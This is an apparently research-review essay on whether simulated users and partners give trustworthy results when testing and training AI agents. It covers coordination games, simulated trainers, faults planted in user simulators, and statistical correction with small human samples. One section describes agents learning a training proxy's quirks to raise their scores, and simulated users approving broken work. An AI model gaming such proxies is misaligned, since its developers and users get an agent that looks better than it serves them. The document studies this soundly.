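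In a pilot study, ten people trained an agent from scratch for 15 trials and then played with a human expert, who took over the agent's side of the tray. Five did about equally well with both, and five did worse with the agent. Because everyone played with the agent first, practice may have made the expert look better.

### A case where a simple proxy was enough

People's behaviour is sometimes easy to simulate. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, asked people to move a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The size of the circle depended on the person's action *h* and the machine's action *m*. In the simplest version, it was

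c = ½h² + ½m²,

so the circle was smallest when both actions were zero. The machine didn't have this formula and couldn't observe the circle. It could only observe what the person did.

The machine learned by alternating between trials in which it held its action at its current guess and trials in which it moved along with the person's hand. Suppose the machine has the right value for the person's best action, 0, but its guess for its own is 0.6. When it moves with the person, *m* = *h* + 0.6. The person can reduce *m* only by making *h* negative, and the circle is smallest at *h* = −0.3, where *m* is 0.3. The machine takes 0.3 as its new guess. The same procedure then gives 0.15, 0.075 and so on, so the person's compromises gradually lead the machine to the right answer, 0.

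Eighty people played this version, ten from each of eight starting guesses. Another 60 played three harder versions, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. The machine's guesses converged on the best values in all four versions within ten rounds of updates. Isa and colleagues also simulated a person who always makes the best possible response, and the results closely matched those of the 80 participants.

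But these participants mostly had to react within each trial and had little to learn from one trial to the next, whereas the machine learned between trials. They could see the cost at every moment and had at least ten seconds to find the best position. The software reversed the mouse controls at random so that people couldn't memorise where that position was. The researchers also screened out anyone who repeatedly failed to get close to the best position in check trials, which would make the remaining participants more like the simulation.

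Isa and colleagues say a key limitation is that they told people what to minimise. They hope to use the method for devices such as exoskeletons, which support the wearer's movements. After a month, a wearer may walk differently than on the first day and want different help. A simulated wearer would have to change in the same way, and nobody could work out those changes from a formula for the size of a circle.

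### Simulated teachers don't get tired

People can also change an agent by teaching it. In interactive reinforcement learning, a trainer watches the agent practise and either judges its last action or recommends the next one. An agent may need thousands of pieces of advice, so researchers often use a simulated trainer.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, gave their simulated trainers three settings. Accuracy is the chance that a piece of advice is right, availability is the chance that the trainer gives advice at a given step, and knowledge determines which situations the trainer can advise on. In one task, the agent had to rock an underpowered car back and forth to get it out of a valley, and some trainers could advise only when the car was on the left-hand slope.

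For simulated trainers that recommend actions, the researchers took the "realistic" settings of 94.9% accuracy and 47.3% availability from an earlier trial with people. A "pessimistic" trainer had half the accuracy and half the availability. The researchers then compared an agent that used each recommendation once with an agent that stored it for later. The second agent followed stored advice 80% of the time at first, and less often in later episodes.

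With the realistic trainer, the agent that stored advice learned almost immediately, well ahead of the other agent. With the pessimistic trainer, it did worse than the other agent because it kept repeating bad advice. A researcher who guessed the trainer's accuracy instead of measuring it could easily have chosen the wrong agent.

Giving simulated trainers realistic averages still leaves out how real trainers change over time. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) report that people give less feedback over time, and that less of it is positive. People also respond to how the agent is doing. In one study they gave more praise when they saw the agent improving, while in another their praise declined once it was doing what they had suggested. Bignold and colleagues' simulated trainers stay equally accurate and available throughout. If real trainers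 stop giving advice after a few episodes, storing advice should be even more useful than the simulation suggests, because an agent that doesn't store advice needs its trainer to keep giving it.

The simulation may also be unfair to the agent that stores advice. The simulated trainer never comments twice on the same situation, on the assumption that the agent has recorded the answer. But a person who saw the car repeatedly going the wrong way would probably correct it. The agent may therefore have done poorly with the pessimistic trainer partly because that trainer does not react to whether its advice is followed.

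Arzate Cruz and Igarashi conclude that results with simulated trainers can differ from results with people, and that more studies are needed to find out which features of human feedback cause the difference. One method that learns from praise and criticism had outperformed some alternatives with a simulated trainer. Other researchers then compared it with direct advice, using real people as trainers, and found that advice took less training time and worked better. The two studies made different comparisons, so the second result doesn't reverse the first. People also found giving advice less frustrating, which a simulated trainer could not have shown.

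### Do people teach a robot that expects to learn?

How people teach may depend on whether they think the agent is trying to learn from them. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) studied this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a cooking game in which a person and a robot work together but only the person knows what the two are making. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot works out a person's goal from their actions while both try to achieve it.

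Suppose the person wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing meat. Someone who ignored the robot might prepare bread next, which fits both meals. Someone trying to teach it would start with tomatoes if they wanted soup, and do nothing for a turn if they wanted a sandwich. Waiting wastes time unless the robot expects to be taught, in which case it can rule out soup because a person who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

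In simulations with four possible recipes, success depended much more on the kind of simulated human than on the version of the robot. When the simulated human made no errors, pairs made the right meal 94% of the time if the human taught and 70% if it didn't, averaged over four versions of the robot. When the human made some errors, the rates were 91% with teaching and 41% without. Averaged over the simulated humans, the four robots' success rates ranged from 66% to 77%. Researchers who simulated the wrong kind of person could therefore badly misjudge all four robots.

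Malik and colleagues then had 12 people play with two virtual robots. They told participants that one was a "student" that expected to be taught, and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. Each person played four games with each robot, with two to five possible recipes. The student did better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no difference with two, three or four. Ten people preferred the student.

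Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said that with either robot she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that people teach whether or not the robot expects it, and that the student did better because it could interpret their actions. A proxy cloned from people cooking alone would not teach, so it would probably make the student look worse than it is.

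The researchers call the study very preliminary. Ten of the participants had a technical background, and the result for five recipes is based on 12 games with each robot. Each robot also always had the same description, so the study can't show what people would have done if they had believed something else about the same robot. Researchers could give half the participants the wrong description, explain this afterwards, and record which ingredient people choose first. If the description doesn't affect that choice, a proxy may not need to represent what people believe about the robot.

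### Training partners to adapt

Researchers can make a proxy that learns by training it together with the agent, but the two develop private conventions. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained this way succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with new ones. They also cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. In the soup-and-salad game, for example, both agents score nothing with at least one partner.

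Loftin and Oliehoek suggested ordering learners so that each one adapts to a simpler one, and Biswas and colleagues based a training method on this idea. They used a version of Overcooked with three salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each player. The players can't talk, so they have to agree on a salad by watching each other. The researchers first wrote partners with fixed preferences, then trained a second set of partners to adapt to them. They froze this second set and trained the agent with it, as a proxy for adaptive people.

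Existing agents succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners but only 35% to 56% of the time with new adaptive proxies, compared with 82% for the NestRL agent. The existing agents succeeded 68% to 92% of the time after they too trained with adaptive proxies, so most of the improvement came from the training partners rather than the agent's design.

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, the strongest of the existing agents. The participants succeeded 79.6% of the time with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Their success rate also rose over the five games with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE.

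These figures are very close to the 82% and 56% that the two agents achieved with adaptive proxies. Anyone who had tested PACE only with fixed partners would have expected about 95%. This is the best evidence here that an adaptive proxy can predict results with people better than a fixed one. But it comes from two agents, each tested with its own set of proxies. The p-value implies a standard error of about 11 points for the difference between the agents' results with people, so a match this close must be partly luck.

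Because the proxies learned from partners that never changed their choices, they usually adapt by waiting to see which salad the other player is making and then following. The NestRL agent trained with partners that wait, so it learned to go first and did so in about 80% of games. The existing agents went first less than half the time, which often left both players waiting. NestRL thus resembles the stubborn agent in the soup-and-salad game, which does well with people who switch readily. It might do less well with people who choose their favourite salad and expect the agent to follow.

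Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt in other ways, and plan to build partners based on human data. Their proxies also stay frozen during testing. They respond to the agent as an experienced player might, but never start as beginners who have to learn where the plates are.

Language models could in principle carry notes from one session into the next. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) report that language-model agents in a colour-matching game planned around their partners and asked for clarification without special training. This is evidence that the agents react to a partner within a session, but not that they would improve over several sessions at the rate people do. A model may improve less than a person would if it already knows how to play, or faster if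 it keeps perfect notes.

### Comparing a proxy's learning curve with people's

To test whether a proxy learns as people do, researchers would need to record every game from the first one. They want to measure the effect of practice, which ordinary comparisons of agents treat as an error to cancel out. The participants should be new to the task, and each run of the proxy should start afresh with the same instructions. Each participant and each run should play the same number of games with the same agent.

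The comparison has to include individual learning curves, because averages can hide how people learn. Suppose ten people each fail until they suddenly understand the agent, and succeed from then on. One understands it after the first game, another after the second, and so on. Their average success rate rises by ten percentage points a game. A proxy that improved at that steady rate would match the average but resemble none of the ten people. An agent trained with it would get no practice with partners who switch suddenly from failing to succeeding.

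Some participants should play with a frozen agent, to measure how quickly people learn when their partner stays the same. Others should play with an agent that is still learning, to test whether the proxy also reproduces how people and agents adapt to each other, including cases where both change their behavior at once and fail to coordinate again.

Once people have settled into a routine, the researchers could change one of the agent's habits and count how many games people and proxies take to recover. They could then introduce an unfamiliar agent. Someone who has mainly learned the task should do fairly well with it from the start, but the scores of someone who has mainly learned the old partner's habits will fall. A proxy could match people's scores until then and still have learned something quite different.

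The test should also include at least two agents, preferably one that is easy to work with at first and one that rewards practice. If people prefer the easy agent after one game and the other after ten, a useful proxy should switch its preference after about the same number of games.

The human study of CooT may already provide some of the necessary data, because people played eight games in a row with each agent. Researchers could give a learning proxy the same sequence of games and compare its scores with people's game by game. But each person played with four agents in turn, so only their first eight games show how a newcomer learns. That leaves about nine people per agent if the researchers balanced the order.

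## Whether a proxy can be checked and its results corrected

The middle position on proxies treats them as instruments whose adequacy depends on their use. A proxy that never improved with practice would fail a comparison with people's learning curves, but it might be adequate for a study in which people meet an agent only once. Researchers can therefore state what they want a proxy for, test it against people for that use, and rely on it for nothing else.

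The evidence supports judging each proxy by its use better than it supports trusting or rejecting all proxies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet imitated a τ-bench customer poorly but gave accurate success rates, and the cloned Overcooked partners were a better guide to agents trained without human data than to agents trained with a similar clone. Zhou and colleagues offer their index as an audit to run before using a simulator, but say the index can't replace its components.

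It is hard to decide how far a successful test of a proxy applies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a language model matches people in some experiments and then use it alone in related ones. In one comparison it reviews, covering 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A model that found an effect four times in five, whether or not people showed one, would produce similar figures. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) says that success on some tasks "isn't sufficient evidence" for related ones.

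### Three levels of testing

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* separates three things researchers might want from simulated users. The first is to rank agents in the same order as some trusted reference. The second is to behave, as a population, like a population of people, for example in how much they write and how often they report bugs. The third is to keep the original person's goal, limits and manner in each replay of a recorded session.

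A simulator can do well at one level and fail at another. If the goals of 100 simulated customers were shuffled so that each pursued another's, the population would look exactly right, but all 100 replays would be wrong. A simulated user who typed only "good" or "bad", always accurately, would rank agents perfectly without resembling any real user.

Real replays contain similar failures. One person wanted to start a YouTube channel and chose alternate history as its subject. The simulated user chose digital mysteries, then asked for a name, logo and banner to match. This replay received the maximum score on two earlier measures of whether a simulated user keeps to its goal, presumably because it was still about making a YouTube channel.

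In another replay, the simulated user remembered to ask for a logo and banner. One agent delivered both image files, while another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. Yet the simulated user called each result "perfect", so its feedback could not help rank the two agents.

An overall success rate can also hide differences in which conversations fail and why. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore compares the kind of failure in each pair of real and simulated conversations. When Llama simulated the user, the paper's method did not come closest to real users' 61% success rate, but it was at or near the top in reproducing the agent's particular mistakes.

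As with the shopping doubles, how accurately we can fairly expect a simulation to replay a person's behavior depends on how consistent that person is. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used long interviews to simulate 1,000 people and asked the real people the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart. The simulations predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated them.

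### Ten deliberate faults

A high score on a test of simulators is useful only if bad simulators score low. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* checked this by damaging a simulator on purpose. For each real session, it ran an ordinary replay and a damaged one with the same agent, opening message and files. It tested ten faults this way.

| Fault | What the researchers changed |
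|---|---|
| Favouritism | The user excuses the errors of one chosen agent |
| Lasting grudge | Annoyance with the original agent becomes a permanent trait |
| Approving broken work | The user accepts work with errors or missing parts |
| Stopping early | The session ends before the user can ask for corrections |
| Telling all at once | Requirements that should emerge later come at the start |
| Wrong goal | The user pursues a plausible alternative |
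| No limits | The user's firm requirements disappear from the profile |
| Wrong manner | The user writes in a contrasting style |
| Helping to debug | The user diagnoses problems and suggests fixes |
| Wrong language | The user changes language after the opening message |

They then scored both kinds of replay with measures adapted from three earlier test suites. A suite detected a fault if at least one of its measures gave the damaged replays reliably lower scores. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. All three missed favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Their combined scores were higher for populations of users who approved broken work. The researchers' own suite, which tests all three levels, detected all ten faults.

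Those researchers both chose the faults and designed the suite, partly in response to the gaps they had found, so a perfect score is less surprising than it sounds. They also applied the older suites to sessions those suites weren't designed for. The result would be more convincing if another laboratory invented ten new faults and the suite caught most of them.

The counting rule also makes some narrow differences look large. Favouritism lowered agreement with the reference ranking by 0.04 on the new suite's measure and by 0.03 on SimulatorArena's, but only the first counted as detection because the second's margin of error included zero. For stopping early, the new suite's best measure of individual replays rated the sound replay higher in 56% of pairs, compared with 71% for SWE-Together's and 50% for guessing.

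Stopping early is also a fault that can improve a score. The undamaged simulated users wrote more messages than real people do, so cutting their sessions short brought the length closer to the human average and raised some population measures. A laboratory that tuned its simulator to match average session length could end up with simulated users who leave before inspecting the work.

Detecting that a simulator is faulty on average is much easier than identifying which replays are bad. When the researchers set a threshold that let through 5% of the replays with damaged goals, limits, manner, language or role, their best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones. With real people's sessions, it kept 68%, compared with 28% for the best older measure. The suite can therefore show that a simulator has a problem, but a developer could not use it to clean up a set of simulated conversations without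 discarding most of them.

### Six simulators and 351 real sessions

The same study then compared six undamaged simulators on 351 sessions. In these sessions, 348 people using 23 languages had worked with agents on things like web apps, games and design files. Three of the simulators were general models given a profile of the original user. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the other three scores.

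| Simulator | Ranking agents | Population | Individual replays | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator came first at all three levels. SimulatorArena ranked agents most accurately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67 compared with 0.44 for Sonnet 5. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so SimulatorArena put about six pairs in the wrong order and Sonnet 5 about ten. SimulatorArena is probably the better choice for comparing agents, even though Sonnet 5 has the higher overall score.

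The reference ranking also has problems. It comes from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each message in both the real and simulated sessions as an acceptance, a correction or a rejection. If it mislabels a certain kind of polite message, the same error will occur in both sets. The formula also counts the end of a session in the agent's favour, though some people stop because they have given up.

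MIMESIS ranked last in this comparison, although Phan and colleagues found that it beat leading general models on four other tests of user simulation. One possible reason is that it received only a goal and the agent's text here, and a simulated user who can't open the files will have trouble judging a web app. That limitation wouldn't matter in a customer-service conversation, so the low rank is weak evidence against using MIMESIS there.

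### Obeying instructions and losing patience

Some tests check only whether the simulated user did what the benchmark told it to do. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) ran 375 customer-service tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent and seven models as the customer. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each customer's private instructions into a list of four to eight criteria, and later graded the conversations. A customer had to meet every criterion to pass, so one with a 97% chance of meeting each of six criteria would pass only about 83% of the time.

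In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when one caller opened with a name and phone number. Such violations lowered the agent's success rate by only about four points on average, so a developer looking at success rates would hardly notice them. But in successful conversations they saved the agent about one tool call each, so an agent that trained with these customers would get less practice at finding information itself.

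Jain and Sandhu say that their score measures "contract adherence, not human realism", and the two can conflict. Many real callers start with their name and number. A simulated caller who does the same breaks the rule against volunteering details, while one who waits to be asked for every detail may score perfectly but resemble few real customers. The score is still useful for a benchmark of whether agents ask the right questions, because an agent doesn't need to ask them if the customer answers in advance.

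The grading missed some mistakes. In the phone-support tasks, the software recorded what customers did as well as what they said. The records showed that the customer had skipped a required action in 54 conversations, 23 of which had passed every criterion.

Jain and Sandhu also suggest deciding what pass rate a study needs from a proxy and then buying the cheapest model that reaches it. Gemma-31B passed 84.5% of the time at about 1.8 cents per conversation. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 86.4% of the time but cost more than three times as much, which would not be worth it for most purposes.

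Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested how simulated shoppers react when an agent performs badly, which can't be judged from their obedience. They collected 4,146 conversations between 897 people and two shopping assistants, one helpful and one that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and used a deliberately damaged search system. Participants didn't know which assistant they had, and they reported more than twice as much frustration with the bad one (0.16 against 0.06).

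The researchers then built simulated shoppers using only conversations with the good assistant and paired them with the bad one. One kind saw the three most similar human conversations before each message, and another was a model trained on the conversations. Both became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. A shopper given only written instructions stayed patient, although the instructions told it to leave if it got too annoyed.

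This is a good test because developers mostly want simulators for agents that don't exist yet. But a language model judged the simulated shoppers' frustration from the text, and its judgments of real shoppers correlated only 0.168 with what those shoppers reported. Human readers did no better, at 0.12. The test therefore shows only that the simulated shoppers seem frustrated to an outsider. It also covers only one kind of bad assistant, so a simulated shopper that reacts realistically when an assistant misreads keywords might still tolerate one that endlessly repeats itself.

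Kim and colleagues ran a related check with coding agents, replacing the recorded agent with a more proactive one. With their own simulator, the proactive agent won 66.3% of the time. They take a higher win rate as a sign that the simulated user noticed the difference. This assumes that the real programmers would also have preferred the proactive agent.

The better simulated shoppers in ConvApparel could still be told apart from real ones. A model trained to distinguish real from simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. This may not matter much. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary also titled *ConvApparel*, mention flawless grammar as one of the giveaways, and that probably won't change which jacket an assistant recommends. They say it is still unclear how lifelike a simulator must be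 to train a good agent.

### When agents learn a proxy's habits

Training demands more of a proxy than testing does because the agent keeps changing in whatever way raises its score. If the proxy responds well to a habit that people dislike, the agent will learn that habit. The Hanabi challenge withheld its proxies for this reason.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured with real people how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, with the same judges, and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a general model told to play a user. Another used the same underlying model but had learned to write users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

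The judges then scored the assistants, from 0 to 100, in new conversations with several simulated users.

| Simulated user in the test | Before training | Trained with role-player | Trained with WildChat user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| WildChat user from a later period | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points with the role-player but only 12 with the others. The assistant trained with the WildChat user gained about 20 points with everyone, and matched the first assistant even with the role-player.

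Next, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants. At each turn they saw both replies side by side and chose one to continue from. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-player over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat user over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

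A gain of 20 points in simulation therefore brought people almost no benefit in one case and some benefit in the other. Both assistants trained with the same judges, so the judges don't account for the difference. Suh and colleagues think the role-player was too predictable. Real users phrase things confusingly, skip steps and change direction, so an assistant trained only on tidy requests does worse as a conversation goes on. In their simulated tests, the gap between assistants grew with each turn when the partner was the WildChat user and stayed flat when it was a role-player.

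They also tried to improve the role-player. On WildBench, an automatically graded set of 1,024 real conversations, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Giving the role-player a real opening message raised the win rate to 59.9%, and varied personas raised it to 61.3%. Using a larger model to play the role made no significant difference. The assistant trained with the WildChat user won 68.4% of the time, or 75.0% with a larger version of that user.

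WildBench's conversations come from WildChat too, though not from the part used in training, so it may favour the WildChat user. The study with people doesn't have this problem, but it included only the simplest role-player, so we don't know how much people would have liked the assistant trained with personas. The participants also did only writing tasks. In WildBench, the choice of simulated user made a big difference to creative writing but no significant difference to maths or coding, where a correct answer matters more than how the conversation goes.

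The results suggest that if an agent does much better with its training partner than with other simulated users, it has probably learned that partner's quirks. This warning sign is easy to check for, but the evidence for it comes from only three assistants that people have tried.

### Correcting a simulated result with a small human sample

Even a biased proxy can help if researchers measure the bias. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. The researchers take another 100 tasks at random from the same pool and run each one with a simulated user and with a person. On these shared tasks, the agent succeeds 72% of the time with simulated users and 60% with people. The simulation is therefore 12 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is

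0.75 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.63.

This is higher than the 60% measured with people because the shared tasks seem to have been slightly harder than the others. With simulated users, the agent scored 72% on the shared tasks and 75% on the others.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method and show that it works whatever the source of the predictions. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages, under the name of the difference estimator. Its variance is

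σ²(s) / N + σ²(y − s) / n,

where s is the result with a simulated user (1 for success, 0 for failure), y is the result with a person, N is the number of simulated-only tasks and n is the number of shared tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction. With the human sample alone, the variance is σ²(y) / n.

N is large, so the first term is small. The gain in precision therefore depends mainly on whether y − s varies less than y, which depends on how often the person and the simulated user get different results on the same task. If they differ on 20 of the 100 shared tasks, σ²(y − s) is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186. The variance of the corrected estimate is then 0.1875/1,000 + 0.186/100, or about 0.0020, which gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points and an interval from 54% to 72%. The 100 people alone would give a standard error of 4.9 points,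 so the simulation improves precision only slightly.

If the results differ on more than about 24 tasks, the corrected estimate is less precise than the human sample alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

estimate = 0.60 + λ(0.75 − 0.72).

With λ at 1, this is the original correction, and with λ at 0, it ignores the simulation. The best weight for an average is

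λ = Cov(y, s) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(s)),

where Cov(y, s) measures how strongly success with a simulated user goes together with success with a person. The table shows the effect in this example. The human sample alone always has a standard error of 4.9 points.

| Shared tasks with different results | Standard error, full correction | Best λ (approximate) | Standard error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
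| 15% | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 30% | 5.5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 0.1 | 4.9 |

In the last row, the simulation gave the researchers essentially no benefit. With a large enough sample, the weighted estimate is never worse than the human one, but researchers have to estimate λ from the same shared tasks, and with only 10 or 20 tasks their estimate of λ could easily be inaccurate.

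A perfectly lifelike proxy may not help either. Suppose every task has a 60% chance of success with any user, real or simulated. The simulated average is then exactly right, but a real and a simulated user will get different results on 48% of tasks by chance, and one result doesn't help predict the other. The best weight is zero, because a proxy helps only if it predicts which tasks people will fail, and here every task is equally likely to fail. When tasks do differ in difficulty, researchers can run each one several times with simulated users and use the average as s. This removes much of the random variation in the simulated results at little cost.

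Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, use this to plan studies. They treat human participants as the gold standard and calculate how many more participants would add as much information as the predictions do. In the 20% row, for instance, 100 people plus the simulation are about as informative as 145 people. Their power analysis then finds the best mix of human participants and predictions, given that predictions cost much less. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometrics, similarly concludes that simulated subjects can "amplify, rather than fully replace" human ones.

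The correction applies only to the agent, tasks and people in the sample. A simulator that overstates one agent's score by 12 points may overstate another's by two, so comparing two agents requires human results with both. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study this kind of comparison in randomised experiments, and their *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) describes software for the analysis. A larger simulation also does not help if the 100 people are unlike the agent's eventual users. If they all speak Standard American English, the corrected score will be an estimate only for speakers of that dialect.

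The tasks given to both people and simulated users also have to be a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities. If researchers give people only the tasks on which the simulation looks suspicious, they will measure an unusually large bias and subtract it from all the results. They can still assign more people to tasks where the proxy is least reliable, as long as they correct each group of tasks separately. Suppose a benchmark is half retail and half airline tasks, and the difference between people and simulated users has a standard deviation three times as large in the airline half. Assigning 75 of 100 people to the airline tasks makes the variance of the correction about 20% lower than an even split would. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to choose the split before any human responses are available.

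### Simulating broadly and checking a part with people

Hullman and colleagues also describe a more modest use of proxies, "simulate-then-validate", in which simulation only helps researchers decide what to test with people. A team could run 20 versions of an agent on 1,000 tasks each with simulated users for $3,000, at the 15 cents a conversation that Barres and colleagues paid. For about the same money, people could try six of the versions on 100 tasks each, at $5 a task.

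It would be better to take the best four and two others at random than to take the best six, because a proxy can also reject good agents, as the fixed partner did with the stubborn agent in the soup-and-salad game. If one of the randomly chosen versions does as well with people as the top four, the team should distrust the simulated ranking.

Because of regression to the mean, the team should also run the chosen versions again with simulated users before correcting their scores.

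Human results are a useful check on a proxy only if nobody has tuned the proxy to match them. If a team keeps adjusting its simulated user until its results match those of the same 100 people, the measured bias will be very small, and the team will need 100 new people to find out the actual bias.
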